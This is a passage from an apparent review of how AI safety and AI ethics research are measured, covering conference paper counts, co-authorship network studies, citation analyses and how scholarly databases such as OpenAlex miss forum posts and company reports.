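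The counts support a modest version of the argument. Two literatures are both meant to protect people from AI, but they use different evidence and mostly different words, and only one of them covers harm to Black people. Titles and abstracts are weak evidence of whether this is exclusion or a division of labour, because that depends on motives and institutions. Silva and Oduro's answer draws on the history of ideas, including a claim that the safety movement descends from eugenics. Readers who reject that history can still accept the counts.

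### A share that stayed flat

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), seems to contradict both counts. It covers what it calls responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. Its compilers ran keyword searches at six conferences, the Tracker's three plus AAAI and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. They found 329 papers in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. The total rose 4.6-fold in six years, while the Tracker's three conferences grew 4.5-fold. Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at the general conferences in 2025. The report describes this share as flat since 2019, apart from a fall at AAAI from about 13% to 8% in the last year.

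Stanford HAI's figures show all four subjects growing, so a decline in privacy or fairness is not hiding growth in safety. Silva and Oduro found that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers while safety rose. Safety and ethics together went from about 5% of their corpus to more than 12%.

The keywords are a more likely cause. The AI Index counts 641 papers on security and safety for 2025. The Tracker counts 744 safety papers for the same year, even though it covers only three of the six conferences and its definition leaves out much of what "security and safety" normally covers. A broader category at more conferences should contain more papers, so either the Tracker's model counts too many or the keyword search misses a lot. CSET's test makes the second more likely, because more than a hundred AI terms found only half of a set of AI conference papers. The Index is a fair guide to how much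 attention responsible AI gets under its established names, but it's poor evidence that safety research has merely kept pace.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers converted each title and abstract into numbers and used a clustering program to group similar papers, without first defining safety. This produced more than 300 topics, which ChatGPT-5 then named. Papers and citations both grew most steeply in topics on safety and robustness. Preference alignment, which trains models on people's choices between answers, passed 200 papers a year by 2025. The method avoids the disputes over class boundaries, but it gives no total for safety, because that would require deciding which topics belong.

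Their corpus is incomplete for 2020 and 2025. For 2020 it has 264 papers from a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, though those three alone accepted 3,669 that year. Growth measured from 2020 is therefore greatly overstated for topics, such as safety, that are published mainly at those conferences. For 2025 it has 18,145 papers, against 25,538 for 2024. This biases their main growth measure, the average yearly rate from 2023 to 2025, downward. A topic that kept the same share of the corpus would seem to shrink by about 7% a year. Safety's growth from 2023 to 2025 is therefore better supported than its growth since 2020.

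## Links between research communities: co-authorship and citation

Safety and ethics researchers publish at some of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning or language conferences. Publishing at the same conferences does not mean that they work together, however. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe AI ethics and AI safety as two overlapping communities. Tensions between them drew wide attention in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. Some of its sharpest critics were researchers who thought it neglected harms that AI was already causing.

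*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, and that the few links between the two depend on a small number of people. Readers can calculate the 83.1% from the paper's other figures, but its evidence for the dependence on a few people is weak.

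### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Four of the venues cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet in the bibliographies they used.

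The study used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of each field, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. In a test on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. However, the safety list also matched 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list matched 56%. The study therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the matching papers whose main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

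Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. Roytburg and Miller also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this is exactly 111/120, so it looks like the raw rate of agreement, without kappa's correction for chance.

The model also sorted each paper into safety or ethics, but the network uses labels based on keywords. A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords, across the two lists, that are safety keywords, so a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They score each author the same way, by combining all of that author's papers.

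These labels are crude. "Jailbreaking" is on the safety list and "misinformation" is on the ethics list, so a paper about jailbreaks that mentions misinformation counts as mixed. The safety side is also broad, which is why Silva and Oduro accepted only about a quarter of its labels. Some of the papers they rejected, such as those on cautious reinforcement learning, use safety words in another sense. Silva and Oduro's classification matched Roytburg and Miller's for 97% of papers at the ethics conference FAccT but only 37% at NeurIPS. Many people on the safety side of the network may therefore be general machine learning researchers who happen to work on robustness.

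Roytburg and Miller limited their co-authorship network to the 4,564 authors (22% of the total) with at least two papers in the collection, because the full network was too sparse to analyse. They also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author.

### Where the 83.1% comes from

Homophily is the fraction of links that join members of the same group. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors. Among those that involve an ethics author, 68.2% join two ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because links between the two groups are included in each group's total but counted only once in the overall total.

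Call the number of cross-group links 1. These make up the remaining 26.5% of the links that involve a safety author, so there must be 73.5 / 26.5 = 2.77 times as many links between safety authors. By the same reasoning, there are 68.2 / 31.8 = 2.14 times as many links between ethics authors. Therefore:

overall homophily = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The overall figure is higher because a cross-group link counts against both groups' percentages but only once in the total. For the paper network, the same calculation combines 46.5% for safety and 61.6% for ethics to give the reported 71.2%.

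Some links would fall within a group even if people ignored field when choosing collaborators. Counting both ends of every link, safety authors hold 2 × 2.77 + 1 = 6.55 ends for each link between the groups and ethics authors hold 2 × 2.14 + 1 = 5.29, so safety has about 55% of the total. If the ends paired up at random, the proportion of links within a group would be 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%. The observed 83.1% is about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation. For the paper network, random mixing would give 52%, and the observed 71.2% is only 40% of the way.

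Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the two networks to "bridge" authors. Someone who writes one safety paper and one ethics paper links the two literatures, even if the two sets of co-authors never meet.

### Authors who belong to both sides

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics, but that can't be right under their own definitions. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, so each of their co-authors has at least one pure safety paper and can't be a pure ethics author. If the network contained only pure authors, its homophily would be 100%.

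The cross-group links must therefore involve mixed authors that the calculation assigned to one side, perhaps by whether their score was above or below 0.5. The paper doesn't explain this step. Roytburg and Miller published a conference version in 2026 with the same figures and a link to their code and data, so someone could check how it was done.

Of the 4,564 people in the network, 2,328 (51%) are mixed authors, 1,233 are pure safety authors and 1,003 are pure ethics authors. The network leaves out people with a single paper, only 9% of whom are mixed. People who write more papers have more chances to match a keyword from the other list.

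As a rough calculation, suppose that every repeat author had written exactly two papers. If nobody worked in both fields, an author could become mixed only by writing one of the mixed papers, which are 9.5% of the total, and about 18% of authors would have done so. If authors instead drew their papers at random from the whole collection, about 59% would be mixed. With three papers each, the two figures would be 26% and 81%. The observed 51% lies between the two figures in both cases, so authors do specialise, but far less than they would in two completely separate communities.

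### What the random comparisons miss

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, which are artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. The first kept every link but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept each author's number of links but swapped the partners. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily in the real network was well above that in both.

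Shuffling the authors' labels is too easy a test to pass, however, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each paper counts as safety or ethics, regardless of who wrote it. Each author has two papers, with different co-authors, and another coin toss settles ties. Two people who wrote a safety paper together each have a 3 in 4 chance of being labelled a safety author, because their joint paper counts towards both scores. Their labels will match 62.5% of the time, whereas a shuffle would predict 50%. Colleagues who write all their papers together have identical scores. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label.

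Studies of homophily by race or gender avoid this problem, since neither depends on what a person publishes. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compares real co-authorships across computer science with a random version of the network that keeps each person's number of links. It finds strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. It does not find the homophily among men that some earlier studies reported, possibly because those studies did not control for the structure of the network.

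The 51% baseline is too low. The real figure of 83.1% is probably higher than a fairer test would produce, since many researchers do specialise, but nobody knows by how much.

### Do a few people hold the groups together?

If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, the shortest path from Ana to Chen has two steps and passes through Ben. Roytburg and Miller measured what share of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors passed through the most connected people. They then removed the authors with the most links, 50 at a time, and measured again.

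| Share of cross-group paths through top authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

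The top 1% of researchers lie on 58.0% of the paths between safety and ethics. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels makes the two groups arbitrary, but the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths between them, because famous, prolific researchers connect almost everyone to almost everyone else. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% relate to the boundary between safety and ethics.

The gap from the rewired network is much larger, about 20 points. Rewiring breaks up the teams and laboratories whose members repeatedly write together, so this gap probably reflects how scientists organise themselves in general.

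Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the groups extremely fragile because the share of paths carried by the top 1% of authors falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is only 46 people, who can't carry any paths after they have all been removed. The share is also zero in both random networks.

The top 5%, about 228 people, give a better comparison. When Roytburg and Miller remove 200 authors, the share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. The real network loses the least, although they describe its decline as much steeper than in the random networks.

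The measure is also a poor test of fragility. If a smaller share of paths passes through the top authors, the remaining paths may go around them. To learn whether the groups had separated, Roytburg and Miller would need to count the pairs of safety and ethics authors still connected by any path and measure how much longer those paths had become.

There is somewhat better evidence that well-connected people account for much of the bridging between the two communities. Removing the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the network, raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. Prolific authors have the most links and are also the most likely to have papers on both sides, so some increase was to be expected. The paper's abstract also attributes more than 85% of the bridging to "just 5% of papers", but the matching figure, 88.1%, is for 5% of authors.

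### How many steps apart?

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that average path lengths are nearly the same within and between the groups. They found a clearer difference in the share of pairs with a path of at most three, five or seven steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

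A safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected within five steps than two ethics authors are. Safety authors form a dense network and ethics authors a looser one, and cross-group pairs are connected at a rate between the two. This doesn't fit the picture of two tight communities with a gap between them. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

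Roytburg and Miller put most weight on a comparison with chance, in which shuffled labels give 21.5% at five steps, against the 16.9% they observed. If they had shuffled only the pure safety and pure ethics authors, the result would have been the average for all pairs in the table, about 18.6% for groups of 1,233 and 1,003 people. An average of the table's 23.6%, 15.0% and 16.9% could reach 21.5% only if safety authors greatly outnumbered ethics authors. The shuffle probably also included the mixed authors, who have written more and have more connections. In that case, most of the gap of nearly five points arises because these prolific authors are in the shuffle but not in the two groups, and the divide itself accounts for less than two points.

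### A network of 200 well-known papers

*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science doctoral students, is a smaller study that covers safety but not ethics. It presents co-authorship networks built from 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. The students started from landmark papers, followed prominent researchers and online discussions, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists. More than 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network.

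People who listed different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Most were mid-career and had moved between sectors, for example from a university to a company. The study compares AI safety to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power without merging.

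The choice of papers affects this picture because well-known papers often have long author lists, which make a network look connected. To reduce the effect of large papers, the students divided the weight of each link by the square root of the number of co-authors each person had on the paper. Even so, the links from a 60-author paper have a combined weight of about 230, compared with 1 for a two-author paper.

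Readers of the post asked for a much larger collection of papers. One suggested adding those from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which pair trainees with mentors from other institutions, and estimated that this would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may list their university as their affiliation even when a nonprofit arranged the work, so the students also plan to check whether this has distorted their results.

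### What co-authorship leaves out

These co-authorship networks don't show who reads whom, because nearly everyone who learns from a paper has never written one with its authors. The network would look the same whether every safety researcher read the main ethics papers each year and changed their methods as a result, or none of them had ever read one.

Co-authorship can also overstate the links between fields. A senior researcher with some students working on fairness and others on robustness will have papers in both fields and appear to link them, even if the students never talk to each other and the senior researcher contributed little beyond funding. Roytburg and Miller accept that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still cross between the groups.

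They chose co-authorship because they regard citations as noisier evidence. The doctoral students made the same choice, partly because they could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. These are fair reasons for a study of collaboration, but they leave the question of influence open.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The two literatures had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more alike. The similarity also doesn't show that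 the two fields read each other, since fields can converge on a subject independently. Among the risks when fields coexist but don't engage, they list the rediscovery of ideas without citation.

### Who cites whom

No study seems to have measured how often forum posts, safety papers and mainstream machine learning papers cite each other. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, excludes preprints and forums but acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would need to include them. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* is a project to map both citations and co-authorship, but only for AI ethics.

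The closest evidence comes from interpretability, the largest safety topic in both main conference counts. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) presents a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, built from everything published at two leading language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023. Research on interpretability and analysis was central to the graph and well cited outside its own subfield. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues also surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers by hand, and found that others in language processing build on this work and use its terms. A specialised group can therefore have wide influence that a co-authorship network would not reveal.

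Co-authorship and citation data cover the academic half of interpretability research. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe two communities that study how language models work internally. One developed within academic language processing. The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability and developed largely on online forums, outside traditional publishing. Many in the academic community did not know of the other, while the forum community may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the remaining differences are mostly cultural, since the two communities' methods and goals now overlap.

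When the two communities did meet, they clashed. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many academic researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering methods that the language processing community had already refined. The newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. If the complaint is correct, the newcomers' papers should rarely cite earlier academic work on the same methods, which a citation count could show. Both accounts rely on the experience of people in the field.

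Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports similar complaints and some reasons for the separation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other answers were that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that nobody had the time or wanted to. The article also quotes academics who think claims about AI systems scheming against their developers come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors. A co-authorship network could test that, but it would need a much narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller's.

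Reward models, a standard tool in alignment, score a language model's answers during training. Researchers who evaluate translations and summaries have long built similar programs, called evaluation metrics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares the age of the papers that each literature cites. In 2025, papers cited in work on evaluation metrics were 5.0 years old on average, compared with 3.6 years for work on reward models. About 62% of the citations in reward model papers went to work less than two years old, versus 47% for metrics.

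The study treats this as a sign that reward model researchers are overlooking older insights. That is possible, but papers in a new field would cite mostly recent work anyway. If the number of papers on a subject doubles every year, half of them are less than a year old. The figures would be stronger evidence of neglect if they showed how often reward model papers cite older work on metrics, compared with how much relevant work exists.

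### The field's culture

In the qualitative study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues trace how effective altruism, concern about existential risk and AI safety came together in one community. They examine four ways in which it develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Of these, bibliographic databases mainly record the research papers.

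*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and colleagues' findings as showing a community with close-knit networks and shared jargon that relies heavily on trust and reputation. These traits give the community influence but also risk an intellectual monoculture. Ahmed and colleagues observed the forums and competitions directly, so their evidence is richer than a network diagram, but it can't show how common any pattern is or whether the community has since become more or less closed.

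A citation study could add those numbers if it adjusted for the size of each field. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) measures how inward-looking each subfield of language processing is by the share of its citations that go to its own papers. This raw share can mislead because large fields have more of their own work to cite. If 2% of machine learning papers were safety research, and mainstream authors chose their references without regard to topic, 2% of those references would go to safety papers. An actual share of 2% would therefore show no neglect, while a share of 0.5% would mean that they cited safety work a quarter as often as expected.

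Citation databases mostly track links between papers, so tracing citations to and from forum posts takes extra work. Researchers could search the reference lists of arXiv papers for links to forum posts, and search forum posts for links to arXiv. The two searches would show whether ideas move mainly from the forums into papers or the other way. They would miss anyone who reads an idea on a forum and later cites only the arXiv version, or cites nothing.

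## Forum posts, blogs and company reports missing from scholarly databases

OpenAlex, one of the main bibliographic databases, can link a citation only if it holds both the citing and the cited work. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the software extracts each paper's reference list and matches the entries to works already in the database. OpenAlex usually doesn't hold forum posts, so it records no citation when a paper refers to one.

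Safety researchers have published a lot of their work in forum posts, blogs and company reports. About half of the researchers Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Around the same time, Kirchner and colleagues gathered three forum posts for every alignment paper from arXiv, and Riedel and Deibel's count of technical safety work for 2020 nearly doubled when they added web content.

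No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The 2022 figure may have been too high if the survey reached people mainly through the forum, and the true figure is probably lower now. The Tracker's count of safety papers at the main conferences rose about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, and many of the new authors have presumably never posted on the forum.

### How a work gets into a database

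Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science index little beyond the journals, book series and conference proceedings that their selectors have approved. According to Tay, a librarian in Singapore, Scopus contains around 90 million works and OpenAlex more than 464 million.

OpenAlex, run by a nonprofit, is larger because it doesn't select journals. It collects records from places where publishers and authors already register or deposit their work, mainly Crossref and DataCite, the agencies that register DOIs. Other sources include PubMed, arXiv, Zenodo (a repository where anyone can deposit a file) and thousands of university repositories. According to OpenAlex's *Getting indexed*, authors who want a work in the database have to get it into one of these places. OpenAlex's published list of main inputs includes no forum or company research site.

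OpenAlex often receives the same paper from several sources and calls each copy a location. According to its *Works Overview*, the software attaches a new copy to an existing work if the two share an identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number, or, failing that, if their titles and authors are similar enough. A copy that matches nothing becomes a new work. The software discards a record only if it has neither an identifier nor a usable title.

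OpenAlex credits papers to institutions by matching the address an author gives to a record in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list that assigns each organisation a code. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that the software can't match an organisation that has no ROR record, or whose record has too little information about the names its staff use. A paper can therefore be in the database without being credited to its authors' institution.

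Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, gathers papers from publishers, preprint servers and PDFs on the web, so it depends less on DOIs. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) draws on 141,710 papers from language processing and machine learning venues. Almost all had a Semantic Scholar identifier, but few of those from general machine learning conferences had a DOI.

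Google Scholar crawls the web for pages that look like scholarly articles. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, used it because it covers more than the alternatives, but warns that its indexing is opaque and that its counts change over time and between queries. Of the five, it is the most likely to contain a forum post, but its counts are the hardest to reproduce.

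### Four works and five databases

The table shows where four kinds of safety research would probably appear under these rules, though individual works will sometimes appear elsewhere.

| Work | Scopus, Web of Science | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum post | No | Only if a repository has a copy | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Article on a company research site | No | Only if a repository has a copy | If there is a PDF or an arXiv copy | Sometimes |
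| System card | No | Only if a repository has a copy | If there is a PDF or an arXiv copy | Sometimes |
| arXiv paper later accepted at a conference | Conference version, if they cover the proceedings | Yes, sometimes twice and often as a preprint | Yes | Yes |

Google Scholar can list a forum post under the wrong title. In *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum explains that Google Scholar guesses a post's title if the page has no tags that state it. Google Scholar may then fail to match the post with citations that give the correct title.

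Whether a bibliometric study counts a system card can depend on whether the company uploaded it to arXiv. OpenAI uploaded the card for its o1 model, so it has an arXiv number and OpenAlex can treat it as a paper. A card published only as a PDF on a company's site has no such number. A company could therefore raise its publication count by uploading its old cards.

ArXiv papers are the easiest of these sources to find but the hardest to count only once, because many are also published at conferences. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that about 80% of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 in Semantic Scholar have an arXiv identifier. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations and preferences, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.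 They posted the paper on arXiv in March 2022 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

Data Leverage References, an online bibliography, shows its own entry for one of the best-known alignment papers beside the OpenAlex entry. The bibliography lists the venue as NeurIPS 2022, while OpenAlex lists arXiv and gives the arXiv DOI. An OpenAlex search that is limited to NeurIPS papers, or that excludes preprints to avoid counting papers twice, could therefore miss this paper.

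Some conferences do register DOIs, and their papers then have one from arXiv and one from the publisher. OpenAlex's pages leave some doubt about whether it merges the two versions. A work can have several DOIs, and OpenAlex displays the published version's in preference to the preprint's. But OpenAlex's *Repositories* warns that a deposit whose only DOI comes from the repository looks like a different paper and becomes a separate work. Miura (2025), a user of the database, praises it for tracking citations to preprints and their journal versions separately, which suggests that many pairs are not merged. A study that counts OpenAlex works should therefore check for duplicates itself.

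### The missing Anthropic papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. They took papers from OpenAlex, using ROR codes to select the institutions and phrases such as "language model" to select the topic. They found no Anthropic papers there and thought OpenAI's coverage might be sparse too, so they collected both companies' publications from their websites. This gave Anthropic 62 papers, after dividing credit among co-authors, with 8,127 citations, which is more citations than they found for New York University.

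Strauss and colleagues explain that OpenAlex omits papers published on company websites but includes most arXiv papers. This can't fully explain the missing Anthropic papers, because Anthropic's researchers also use arXiv, and Strauss and colleagues cite several of their arXiv papers. OpenAlex probably included many of these without recording their authors' employers. An arXiv record often gives names but no employers, and a search by institution code can't find a paper that has no institution attached.

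The same problem probably explains a larger omission. Strauss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations left out the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000. Their topic filter should have included the paper, since its title contains "language models", so the institution filter is the likelier cause. Their data did contain "Aligning language models to follow instructions", OpenAI's web article about the same work, with no citations. They removed duplicates and looked up citations by title, so neither step could connect the article to the paper, which has a different title. Adding the paper would have raised OpenAI's citations by nearly three-quarters.

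Collecting from websites also introduced an imbalance, because informal publications counted for two of the eleven institutions. Strauss and colleagues counted all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including blog posts, except system cards, product promotions and posts that only duplicated a paper. They had no equivalent source for university groups' blog posts. They also didn't collect from Meta's website, and acknowledge that this probably understates the companies' influence.

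### What the rebuild changed

OpenAlex has since replaced its software. Priem (2025), in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, announced the new version on 4 November 2025, along with 190 million additional works from DataCite and institutional repositories. These works are mostly datasets and repository records, so they do not fill the gaps above in coverage of company sites and forums.

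OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* explains that searches leave out the additions by default, because their metadata is poorer and because everyone's result counts would otherwise have jumped suddenly. But this applies only to repository records that were unmatched at the time of the switch. Unmatched records that OpenAlex has harvested since then go into the main corpus. If one researcher deposited a report in a university repository in 2024 and another did so in 2026, a default search would probably find only the later report. The number of such reports would then seem to grow even if researchers deposited the same number every year.

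Conference papers may have become harder to find. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the old and new versions for works published between 2018 and 2024. Records from repositories rose by 540%, while records with a conference as their source fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Some conference papers may still be there under another label, since the number of records with no source rose by 4.7 million. Even so, a study that identifies conference papers by source could count far fewer in the new version than in the old one for the same years.

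OpenAlex's institution data became less complete, then partly recovered. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, analysed over 13 million articles from large commercial publishers and found a decline in affiliation data. He attributed this mainly to publishers giving Crossref too little information, but also found signs of technical problems during the move. OpenAlex later restored institution links for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). Some gaps remained in May 2026. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined 4,645 cases in which the two databases disagreed about a paper's institution. In 1,069 of them (23%), Scopus credited the institution and OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any author. These papers were in top journals, whose records should be better than those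 of preprints.

The most worrying figure for safety research is Miura's estimate, three weeks after the launch, that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from OpenAlex, compared with under 2% for most other preprint servers. The omission was probably not deliberate, because almost all arXiv records were eligible to become works under the rules on an older OpenAlex help page. Miura suspected the cause was the lack of DOIs, which arXiv began to assign only in 2022. The missing papers were concentrated between 2007 and 2021.

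This is one user's calculation, and Miura didn't mention the expansion corpus, so some of the papers may have been in OpenAlex but hidden from default searches. If the gap is real, it distorts estimates of growth as well as totals. If researchers posted 100 safety papers on arXiv every year, and OpenAlex held 70% of those from 2021 and 98% of those from 2023, the field would seem to have grown by 40% in two years. OpenAlex's plans for the second quarter of 2026 included fixing several arXiv bugs, but the examples it gave didn't include missing papers.

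Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Strauss and colleagues' search on the rebuilt database. The restored affiliations may have linked some papers to Anthropic, and a single query with the company's ROR code would show how many. Work that exists only on the company's website is probably still missing.

### Ways to get informal work indexed

An author can give a forum post a DOI by depositing a copy on Zenodo for free. Each deposit takes a little time, and few people would do it for all their old posts. A forum could register DOIs for all its posts, but it would have to pay a registration agency, keep the pages available indefinitely and decide how to handle edits. If a post later became a paper, the forum would also have to record the paper's DOI with the post's, or databases would list the two as unrelated.

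A cheaper option might be for a forum to publish a feed in the format that university repositories use. OpenAlex checks about 5,000 such feeds every day, and a repository can email to ask to be added. The first time OpenAlex reads a feed, it collects all past records, so setting up a single feed could bring in every post since the forum opened. Whether OpenAlex would accept a discussion forum as a repository is untested.

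Google Scholar might index forum posts if their pages included the right tags. In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, one participant thought that offering each post's reference in BibTeX, a standard text format for bibliographies, would be easy but only mildly useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. The owner of gwern.net replied that a small set of page tags, copied from another writer's pages, had been enough to get that site indexed, though the owner wasn't sure which of them mattered. Adding tags would take a forum's developers very little work, but nobody outside Google could guarantee that the posts would be indexed.

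The most reliable way to get a forum post into scholarly databases is to put a version on arXiv, since most databases already take papers from there. Supporters point out that posts on arXiv are easier to find and can collect citations. One forum member who had posted three pieces of work there reported 57 citations for the oldest, while Google had not yet recorded any for the other two, which were about a year old. Most of the work is rewriting, because arXiv's moderators expect something that looks like a conference paper. A forum therefore probably couldn't export its posts automatically. Notes, questions and half-finished arguments would need so much rewriting that their authors might as well write a new paper.

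Researchers can count posts without waiting for databases to index them, using the collection that Kirchner and colleagues released or a public copy of LessWrong posts. The LessWrong copy includes each post's date, address, title, text and author's username, but not employers or formatted reference lists. To compare institutions, researchers would have to match usernames to people, and people to employers. Such copies also go out of date unless somebody maintains them.

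COMET, a collaboration that improves the records attached to DOIs, has done much of this work for arXiv's nearly three million papers in pilot projects. COMET (2026) converted the PDFs of all arXiv works up to December 2025 to text, had a language model extract each author's affiliation, and matched the results to ROR codes. Anyone with a list of safety papers on arXiv could use this dataset to find Anthropic's papers without depending on OpenAlex's institution links.

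An earlier dataset, COMET (2025), links 738,474 arXiv preprints, about a quarter of arXiv, to their published versions and scores how reliable each match is. Using it should remove many duplicates, but it includes only published versions with a Crossref DOI, so it leaves out conference papers that don't have one.

### Should a post count as a paper?

Lack of peer review is a weak reason to exclude posts, since most counts of safety research include arXiv preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed either. A widely discussed forum post may have received more criticism than a preprint that nobody read. Excluding posts also undercounts theoretical work, which appears mostly on the forum.

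The better objection to counting posts is that they are not comparable units. A post can be a long technical report, a two-paragraph question or an announcement. In March 2025, for example, Dan Hendrycks published "On the Rationality of Deterring ASI" on LessWrong. It combines some commentary with the executive summary of "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A count of posts and papers would include both, and removing duplicates by title wouldn't catch the overlap, just as it didn't for InstructGPT.

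Post counts also depend heavily on a few people's habits. Stuart Armstrong wrote at least 208 (6.5%) of the 3,201 articles that Kirchner and colleagues sorted into clusters. If Armstrong had combined every five posts into one paper, the field would have looked smaller with the same amount of research. Academics can also split their results into many papers, but each takes more effort to write than a post, which limits how far they can go. If funders rewarded posts as they reward papers, researchers would have a reason to write more and shorter posts.

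Counting only papers has a different fault, because a researcher who publishes only on the forum gets a total of zero. Riedel and Deibel reported web content in a separate row, so that readers could add it or ignore it. This works for measuring the size of the field, but not for ranking institutions, which requires deciding how much a post counts. A ranking could count only posts that a later paper cites, which would remove most questions and announcements. It would also remove good work that nobody has cited yet, and researchers who rely on OpenAlex would have to find the citations themselves, because OpenAlex links only to works in its own database.

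## Safety research published by AI companies

Scholarly databases contain little of what AI companies publish on their websites, so anyone studying the companies has to compile a separate list. Several research teams and forum authors have done so since 2024. Some studies find that companies dominate safety research, while others find that most companies publish none. Much of the difference comes from which companies and kinds of document each study included.

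### Eighty papers from three companies

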